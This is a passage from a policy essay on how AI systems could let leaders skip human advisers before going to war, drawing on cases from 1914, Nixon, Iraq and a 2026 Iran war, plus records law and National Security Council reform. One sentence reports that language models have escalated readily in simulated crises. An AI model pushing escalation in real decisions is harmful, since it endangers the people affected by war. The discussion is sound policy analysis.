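Some of the resistance may have been intentional. A history published by the Office of the Secretary of Defense describes Laird as too experienced and too well connected in Congress for Nixon's staff to push aside. Henry Kissinger later complained that Laird had suspended reconnaissance flights and taken weeks to resume them after Nixon publicly promised to do so. According to a second-hand story, a drunken Nixon ordered a nuclear strike and Kissinger asked the military chiefs to wait until morning, but Halperin said he knew of no nuclear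 strike being considered.

With an AI system, Nixon could have had a dozen draft strike plans on the first morning. He might have felt less dependent on the Pentagon and more confident about bombing. He would still have had to wait for the carriers, or send bombers from Guam, which the military chiefs thought could attack sooner.

### Should officials be a brake at all?

Trump and Nixon had won elections, unlike the officials who slowed them. Two groups of American scholars disagree about how much this matters. Katyal wants more friction inside the executive branch because Congress has failed to provide enough. He favours departments with overlapping duties, so that the State and Defense Departments have to convince each other, and civil servants who can object without losing their jobs. He praises the State Department's Dissent Channel, which lets diplomats anywhere send the department's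 leaders a cable disagreeing with policy.

Glennon (2014) has the opposite worry, that a network of national security officials already makes policy largely out of public sight and that presidential control is "nominal". If he is right, an AI system that helped a president to supervise those officials would make government more democratic. A Carnegie Endowment commentary on Trump's first term warns that officials who resist one president may get used to doing so and resist the next. It also argues that elected leaders should, within the law, be able to count on officials' support.

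Rebecca Ingber (2018), in *Bureaucratic Resistance and the National Security State*, thinks both sides exaggerate what officials can do. She defines resistance broadly, as anything inside the executive branch that hinders its action. Much of it is "neutral friction", the ordinary work of asking questions and getting other offices to agree, which slows every policy whether or not anyone objects. This is also the friction AI would most easily remove, and few people would notice, since nobody intended it as resistance.

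Ingber judges deliberate resistance partly by its legality. The law requires an officer to refuse to commit a war crime, and it permits an official to raise doubts in a meeting or write a critical memo. An official who refuses a lawful task because she dislikes the policy usually commits no crime but may lose her job, and one who leaks classified information without legal protection may go to prison. Ingber also considers the reason for resisting. Anyone may ask questions over a policy disagreement, but an outright refusal needs a stronger reason, such as illegality.

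By this standard, an open objection from Mattis would have been easy to defend. American executive orders have banned assassination since the 1970s, so he could have objected on legal as well as practical grounds. Pretending to obey is much harder to defend, because it denies the president the chance to answer or overrule the objection. AI monitoring would also expose it more easily than other kinds of resistance.

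Ingber tests her approach on Nixon's last days in office, in August 1974. In the popular version, the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told commanders not to carry out a nuclear launch order from Nixon without first checking with him or Kissinger. Reports from the time suggest he only told them to follow the normal chain of command. Schlesinger worried that Nixon might contact a military unit directly, or that some official might use one to remove Nixon. Ingber thinks the instruction was probably within his authority. Nixon never gave a launch order, so nobody knows whether the precaution would have worked.

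She also warns that friction protects bad policies as well as good ones, and that it helped keep the Guantanamo Bay prison open when Barack Obama wanted to close it. Much of officials' power to resist a president comes from laws and judges, so they cannot replace Congress and the courts. Congress may also do less to restrain a president if it expects his staff to restrain him.

### When waiting is dangerous

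In July 1914 Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia could bring its huge army to the frontier. Once Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, German generals believed each day's delay made defeat more likely. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France two days later. Russia's generals were also in a hurry. The tsar had already cancelled a general mobilisation once, and his chief of staff, Nikolai Yanushkevich, reportedly said he would smash his telephone after the next order so that nobody could cancel it again.

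Each army had good reason to fear being late, but all of them would have been safer if everyone had moved more slowly. The same applies to two leaders with AI systems. The first who can decide a day sooner gains an advantage, but once both can, the advantage disappears and diplomats have one less day to negotiate.

AI might also have supplied a useful objection in 1914. On 1 August Kaiser Wilhelm II hoped that France would stay out of the war and wanted to send the whole army east. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, told him that nobody could rearrange the deployment in time. The general in charge of the railways later claimed he could have rearranged it. A system with the railway timetables might have helped the Kaiser challenge Moltke, but only if the General Staff, which held them, had shared them.

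Nobody was about to attack Britain in 1956 or 2003. Had Trump waited in February 2026, he might have missed a chance to kill Khamenei, which would have been a loss to him but not a disaster for the United States. The argument for speed is strongest when missiles may already be on the way, but then a leader has no time for a long conversation with an AI system either.

Slow government can also make the next crisis worse. Kissinger called the 1969 response "weak, indecisive and disorganized". Wampler finds that Kissinger and Nixon concluded that a major strike had few more drawbacks than a limited one, and that next time they should do nothing or hit hard. In July 1969 Kissinger told colleagues that any action meant to prevent countermeasures "should be a powerful blow". Quick staff work on limited options might have given Nixon an alternative to those two extremes. But the Pentagon did produce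 limited options over the following months, and the chiefs still warned that none was certain to avoid retaliation, so drafting them faster would not have removed that risk.

### An AI system that slows things down

An AI system's work still needs to be checked. Suppose a leader asks for a paper on attacking an air base and receives one with 60 factual claims in two minutes. If an analyst needs ten minutes to verify each claim, the check takes ten hours, and she may need to call other departments. The government then saves little time and consults more people. The experts in the Carnegie exercise similarly wanted to question an AI assistant's recommendations. But a leader reading the paper alone can skip the check, and the paper looks the same whether or not anyone has verified it.

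The system may also advise against war. In the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, Alex de Waal of Tufts University describes testing Anthropic's Claude after the Iran war had begun. He asked for a memo from the national security adviser to the president on joining Israel in an attack on Iran that would begin by killing the supreme leader, using only public material from 26 February 2026 or earlier. Claude wrote it in about four minutes. It gave a rapid collapse of the Iranian government a 10–15% chance, a long regional war 40–50%, and a stalemate with hardliners in control 35–45%. It expected Iran to close the Strait of Hormuz without waiting to see how the fighting went, and urged the president to weigh alternatives such as sanctions and covert sabotage.

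The memo compares well with what Netanyahu told Trump in the Situation Room, but it is weaker as evidence of what Trump would have read. De Waal's prompt invited caution by asking for risks and for how Iran would retaliate. A president who asked how quickly bombing could destroy Iran's missiles might have received a much more encouraging answer. In some simulated crises, language models have escalated readily. De Waal checked that the memo's sources dated from before the attack, but any later news the system had seen could still have influenced which risks it stressed. There is also no way to tell where a figure like 10–15% came from.

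Trump had already heard the warning about the strait, so he would have learned little from a memo by Claude, except perhaps the odds of the outcome he hoped for. A leader who has shut out his critics would gain much more. De Waal's test suggests that such a leader, if he asked, could get a decent warning in four minutes.

### What a leader could skip

A leader can most easily skip people whose absence does not stop the operation. Bombers can take off even if nobody argued against the attack on the first evening, so consulting an AI system is most likely to remove the delay caused by early objections. It could remove the delay of consulting specialists only where someone has written down what they know.

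Consulting an AI system could remove some of the delay caused by legal doubt. In private, a leader can replace a doubtful lawyer with a system that argues his side, and in Washington a brief assurance from the White House counsel may be enough to satisfy everyone else. Blair, however, needed Goldsmith's own answer to satisfy the armed forces. How easily an AI system could remove this delay depends on whether anyone further down insists on a lawyer's own approval.

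Consulting an AI system would leave most of the delays that come from commanders, crews and supplies, except in cyberattacks that run under authority given in advance. When an operation depends on an ally's consent, the delay in getting it would remain too. On 1 March 2003 the Turkish parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from its territory, and an AI system could not have changed the vote. The division that was meant to land in Turkey sailed to Kuwait instead. The invasion began that month without it, because Bush had by then committed too much to turn back over the loss of one front.

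## What could keep human advisers in the decision?

The rules that might keep advisers involved in a decision about war constrain the people around a leader more than the leader. For example, a court has ordered White House staff to preserve their records, but the order does not cover the president. Several of these rules would still be useful because they leave evidence of whom a leader consulted or make the right people easier to consult.

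### Duties to consult

Section 3 of the *War Powers Resolution*, which the U.S. Congress enacted over Richard Nixon's veto in 1973, requires the president to consult with Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities or into situations where fighting is imminent. The House committee that worked on the text explained that consulting meant asking members for advice while the decision was still open, not merely informing them. But the resolution doesn't specify how many members the president must consult, and it sets no penalty for failing to consult them.

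Before the attack on Iran in February 2026, Marco Rubio telephoned the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. Dawn's *How US presidents battle Congress for war powers* reports that he gave a heads-up to all but one, who could not be reached. These calls counted as notification under the committee's definition. Curlee (2026), a former National Security Council official whom the White House removed in April 2025, writes in the essay *The Purge* that Congress was not even notified before the capture of Nicolás Maduro.

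The resolution also requires a president to withdraw forces after 60 to 90 days unless Congress authorises the fighting. That period starts with a particular kind of report. The Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2017) found that only one of the 168 reports presidents sent Congress between 1975 and March 2017 cited the provision that starts it. That report concerned Cambodia's seizure of an American merchant ship, the Mayaguez, in 1975, and the fighting was over when Congress received it. In the Iran war, Trump wrote to Congress on 1 May 2026 that hostilities "have terminated" because a ceasefire had held since early April, but Lawfare (2026) pointed out that American operations in the region continued.

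Congress could insist on being consulted, but it has mostly declined to. A Senate measure on Venezuela failed by one vote in January 2026, and a similar one on Iran failed in June 2025, according to the National Constitution Center's *Does the War Powers Resolution debate take on a new context* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress Declines to Demand a Say in the Iran War* (2026) records the reasons senators gave in March. One argued that limiting the president's military options at a critical moment would increase the danger, and Josh Hawley thought only ground troops needed approval. Ruhl (2026), in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, blames decades of silence in Congress and retreat by the courts. Some members may also prefer not to be consulted so that they can't be blamed for the result.

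By British convention, recorded in the 2011 Cabinet Manual, the House of Commons should have an opportunity to debate military action before troops are committed, except in an emergency. No court can enforce this convention, and the prime minister judges what counts as an emergency. Theresa May joined air strikes on Syria in April 2018 while Parliament was in recess, citing the need for speed and secrecy, and Rishi Sunak ordered strikes on the Houthis in January 2024 without a prior vote.

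Still, the convention has stopped an attack. In August 2013 David Cameron asked the Commons to support the principle of military action in Syria, lost by 285 votes to 272, and dropped the plan. This is the clearest recent case of a duty to consult keeping a leader from using force. The duty worked because Cameron chose to consult before acting and accepted the result.

The National Security Act of 1947 created the National Security Council to advise the president, but it doesn't oblige a president to convene the council before a war. Curlee describes the council as a way to ensure that no president decided without hearing the diplomatic, military, intelligence and economic options, and that may have been the hope. The Act is stricter about covert action, for which the president must normally sign a written finding and report it to the intelligence committees in advance. Congress can therefore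 demand a document before an operation begins, but a signed finding doesn't show that the president consulted anyone.

### Do prompts count as records?

The Presidential Records Act of 1978 makes a president's official papers public property. It does not mention AI, but it almost certainly covers a president's questions to a chatbot and the answers. Its definition of the material, in *44 U.S.C. § 2201* (2024), includes recordings "in analog, digital, or any other form" that the president creates or receives. Purely private material is exempt. The definition also applies to any part of a document that can reasonably be separated from the rest, so a question about Venezuela would probably count even within a long conversation about a president's legacy.

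In practice the law depends heavily on the president. He may destroy records that lack historical or other value once he has the written views of the Archivist, who heads the National Archives. If the Archivist thinks Congress might be interested in them, the president must first wait 60 days. He can also keep confidential advice and national defence material from the public for up to 12 years after leaving office. A conversation about war from Trump's current term could therefore stay closed to the public until 2041, although a later president or a congressional committee could see it sooner.

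The Trump administration's Justice Department declared the law unconstitutional in April 2026. The next day, the White House counsel, David Warrington, issued his own guidance for staff. He told them that the medium of a record did not matter, but that they had to keep text messages only if the messages were the sole record of a decision or contained unique information. Polantz and Sneed (2026), in *Judge halts White House's rollback of presidential records-retention policies*, report that he did not mention the president's or vice-president's own records.

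In *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026), Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on 20 May that the Act is probably constitutional. His opinion identifies three kinds of record at particular risk: electronic records on personal devices, records that the president or vice-president creates himself, and records the president discards. If a president questioned a chatbot on his own phone and then deleted the conversation, that record would fall into all three categories. Bates ordered White House staff to comply, including the National Security Council and Susie Wiles, but the order does not cover Trump or JD Vance, according to CBS News' *Judge orders White House staff to comply with presidential records law*. The administration appealed. *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* (Foretek, 2026) reports that at the hearing on 16 October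 the judges pressed the administration's lawyer on where a president's power over his papers would end.

Federal agencies follow a different law, the Federal Records Act. In August 2026 the National Archives explained how it applies to AI in *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Using an AI system does not by itself create a record. A prompt probably becomes one if an agency saves it in its own systems and an official circulates it or uses it for official business. A conversation stored only on the servers of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic may not count. In one example, an employee asks an AI system preliminary questions for a white paper, then changes the paper's subject and never uses the answers. The questions and answers are probably not records.

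That rule makes sense for most office work, where idle questions aren't worth archiving, but before a war it could leave a misleading file. The National Archives also considers answers that an agency does not act on to be probably not records. An official might ask whether a strike would work, receive a warning, then reword the question and get encouragement. He might keep only the encouraging answer, because that is the one he used. He might also be allowed to destroy the prompts behind a memo once the memo is written.

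The Justice Department argues that record-keeping discourages advisers from speaking frankly to a president. KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) contrasts this with the experience of John Bellinger, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council, whose colleagues sometimes requested Bill Clinton's papers to learn what he and foreign leaders had told each other. The worry about frankness is reasonable, but if the government keeps what advisers write and not the president's exchanges with a chatbot, a president who dislikes leaving records has one more reason to ask the chatbot instead. Keeping both would remove that reason.

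Even a complete record may deter leaders very little. Tony Blair knew that officials would file his July 2002 note promising George W. Bush his support "whatever", and he sent it anyway. The public read it 14 years later. Records probably influence staff more, because an aide who expects questions from Congress next year has reason to make sure the State Department sees the plan. If Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia obtained the prompts they asked for in October, that would test whether Congress can ask such questions sooner.

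### Multiple advocacy and its critics

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), Stanford political scientist Alexander George proposed that advisers with different views argue in front of the president while a neutral manager, normally the national security adviser, keeps the debate fair. The process requires advocates with roughly comparable information, staff and standing, a president who takes part, and enough time for a real exchange. The manager strengthens weak sides, finds someone to defend any option worth considering that has no advocate, and has people other than a plan's supporters check its assumptions.

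By this standard the meetings before the Iran war were poor. Vance argued against the attack without officials from the Treasury or Energy Department beside him. Rubio, who should have been the neutral manager, also ran the State Department and had views of his own. Trump assumed that Iran would surrender before closing the Strait of Hormuz, the kind of belief George wanted someone independent to examine.

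An AI system could help by giving a poorly staffed adviser a decent paper on oil markets by the next morning, or by writing the case for an option nobody in the room supports. However, experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues suggest that people think more widely when someone really disagrees with them than when someone plays devil's advocate. Everyone in the room would know that an AI system told to object was playing devil's advocate, so it would probably widen their thinking less than an adviser who really disagreed.

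The Federation of American Scientists' *The National Security Council's Decision-Making Process* complained to Trump's incoming national security adviser, Mike Waltz, that committees filter out unusual options. George's design also answers this complaint, because under multiple advocacy the departments would not need to agree before a question reached the president.

I. M. Destler replied to George in the same journal, objecting that a process like this depends on the president, who will not keep it up if it doesn't suit the way he works. Much of what has happened since supports him. The Heritage Foundation's *Memo to a New President* says that countless studies have recommended an ideal council and that presidents ignore them as soon as they enter the White House. In early 2025 Trump's senior directors for China, Russia and the Middle East tried to restart the working-level meetings. Curlee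 writes that the White House chief of staff suspended them, and that nobody could resume them without approval from Stephen Miller, the homeland security adviser.

Destler's argument is less convincing about the formal structure of the process. After the Iran-contra scandal, in which National Security Council staff helped to run secret arms sales to Iran, the Tower Commission recommended in 1987 that the national security adviser act as an honest broker. Brent Scowcroft built the present committees on that model in 1989, and every president kept them until 2025, including some who found them tiresome. Officials could still bypass the committees, as Dick Cheney and the defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld often did before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But when a process is established, the people who would normally have met can at least see that they were bypassed.

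### Proposals after the Iran war

Curlee wants the next administration to restore the working-level committees at once, employ 100 to 200 policy experts, and protect dissenting officials from retaliation. Congress capped the council's professional staff at 200 in a law for the 2017 fiscal year, when members thought the council had grown too powerful under Barack Obama, but it never set a minimum. The Tower Commission had advised against fixing the system by law and trusted presidents to correct themselves. Curlee thinks this approach has failed. She lost her job in the cuts, so she is hardly a neutral judge, but she is right that experience is hard to replace. She estimates that a new director takes 12 to 18 months to learn how the departments' work fits together.

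A legal minimum staff size would guarantee that a president had specialists, though he could still ignore them. George H. W. Bush consulted widely with a staff of about 50. The stronger argument for a larger staff is that it would help the government prepare. The State Department did not urge Americans in the Middle East to leave until two days after the attack on Iran began, when airspace across the region had closed. Roughly half a million Americans lived there. Some of that delay was needed to preserve surprise, because a public warning could have alerted Iran. But a few officials with security clearances could have arranged charter flights in advance for after the attack. The American Foreign Service Association (2026) blames the reduced staff for other surprises, such as the closure of airspace over El Paso after two departments deployed anti-drone technology without coordination.

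A Just Security article proposes a reform aimed at permission capture, in which warnings reach a president but are overruled. Whenever a president used force, Congress would receive the intelligence agencies' pre-attack assessment, including how confident they were, what they did not know, who dissented and what the administration assumed about success. The intelligence committees could then compare later claims of victory, or of an end to hostilities, with updated assessments. The article also calls for a review board independent of the director of national intelligence and protected channels for analysts to report pressure.

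As the article admits, this would not stop a president who was determined to act. It could, however, reveal gaps in the agencies' advice that a log of prompts can't. If the agencies had never produced a forecast of how Venezuelans would react to Maduro's capture, that would suggest the president got his forecast somewhere else. But because analysts would know Congress was going to read their work, some might hedge until nothing they wrote could embarrass anyone, though others might write more carefully. Congress would also have to use what it received, and its record on Iran gives little reason to expect that.

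### One system for the staff or one for the leader

The placement of an AI system affects who learns about a question. In CSIS's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into the Next National Security Council*, written for the change of administration after the 2024 election, Benjamin Jensen and Jose Macias propose a model tuned on the council's decision memos and the written conclusions of its past meetings, to be used with new intelligence estimates. Staff would use it to summarise earlier debates and draft questions for each department. If it worked as intended, a query would lead staff to consult departments such as the Treasury, whereas a president using a chatbot on a phone is more likely to get an answer without consulting them.

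The proposal depends on meetings, records and staff, which have lately been disappearing. A model can learn from the conclusions of past meetings only if officials held meetings and wrote the conclusions down. The outgoing administration also has to hand the documents over, which is less certain if presidents own their papers. A small staff has few people to put the model's questions to the departments. Sharing one system would also risk every office repeating the same mistake.

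A leader may prefer a private system. A workable compromise might be to give him a secure one and let the national security adviser see his questions, so the adviser could suggest whom else to ask. Shared systems like this suit leaders who bypass people out of haste, but they do little about a leader who wants to keep a secret from his own officials, because he would notice the arrangement and use a different system.

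Designers could also have systems refer leaders to human advisers. An answer about how a foreign public would react to an invasion could include a note that the system's information was several months old and that the embassy's political section would know more. In the strike example, this would make the leader less sure of himself, so an adviser would be more useful to him. It would also tell him which adviser to call. But if every answer ended with advice to consult someone, people would soon stop reading it. Users can also tell many systems to leave such advice out.

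Hardly anyone tests for this in foreign policy. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 records of research published since 2018 and found 12 papers that evaluated AI for statecraft. Seven of those used stand-ins such as the board game Diplomacy. The other five dealt with military decision support, behaviour in war games, escalation, bias over disputed territory, and the balance between interests and ethics. There may be more testing than this count shows, because the screening relied mostly on titles and abstracts and governments may run classified tests. Pozniak and Sania suggest that evaluators check whether a system marks its uncertainty, offers options that avoid escalation and recognises when a person should review its work, but they report no results from such checks.

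Tests in other fields suggest that it is feasible to measure whether AI systems refer leaders to human advisers. OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024), a set of short factual questions, counts wrong answers separately from questions that a system declines to answer. Its HealthBench (2025) uses 5,000 medical conversations, including some in which the right response is to send the user for emergency care. A foreign policy version could ask about a planned raid and give credit for naming the office that holds the missing facts. It would also need human participants who were free to ignore the referral, because a referral only helps if the person reading it contacts that office.
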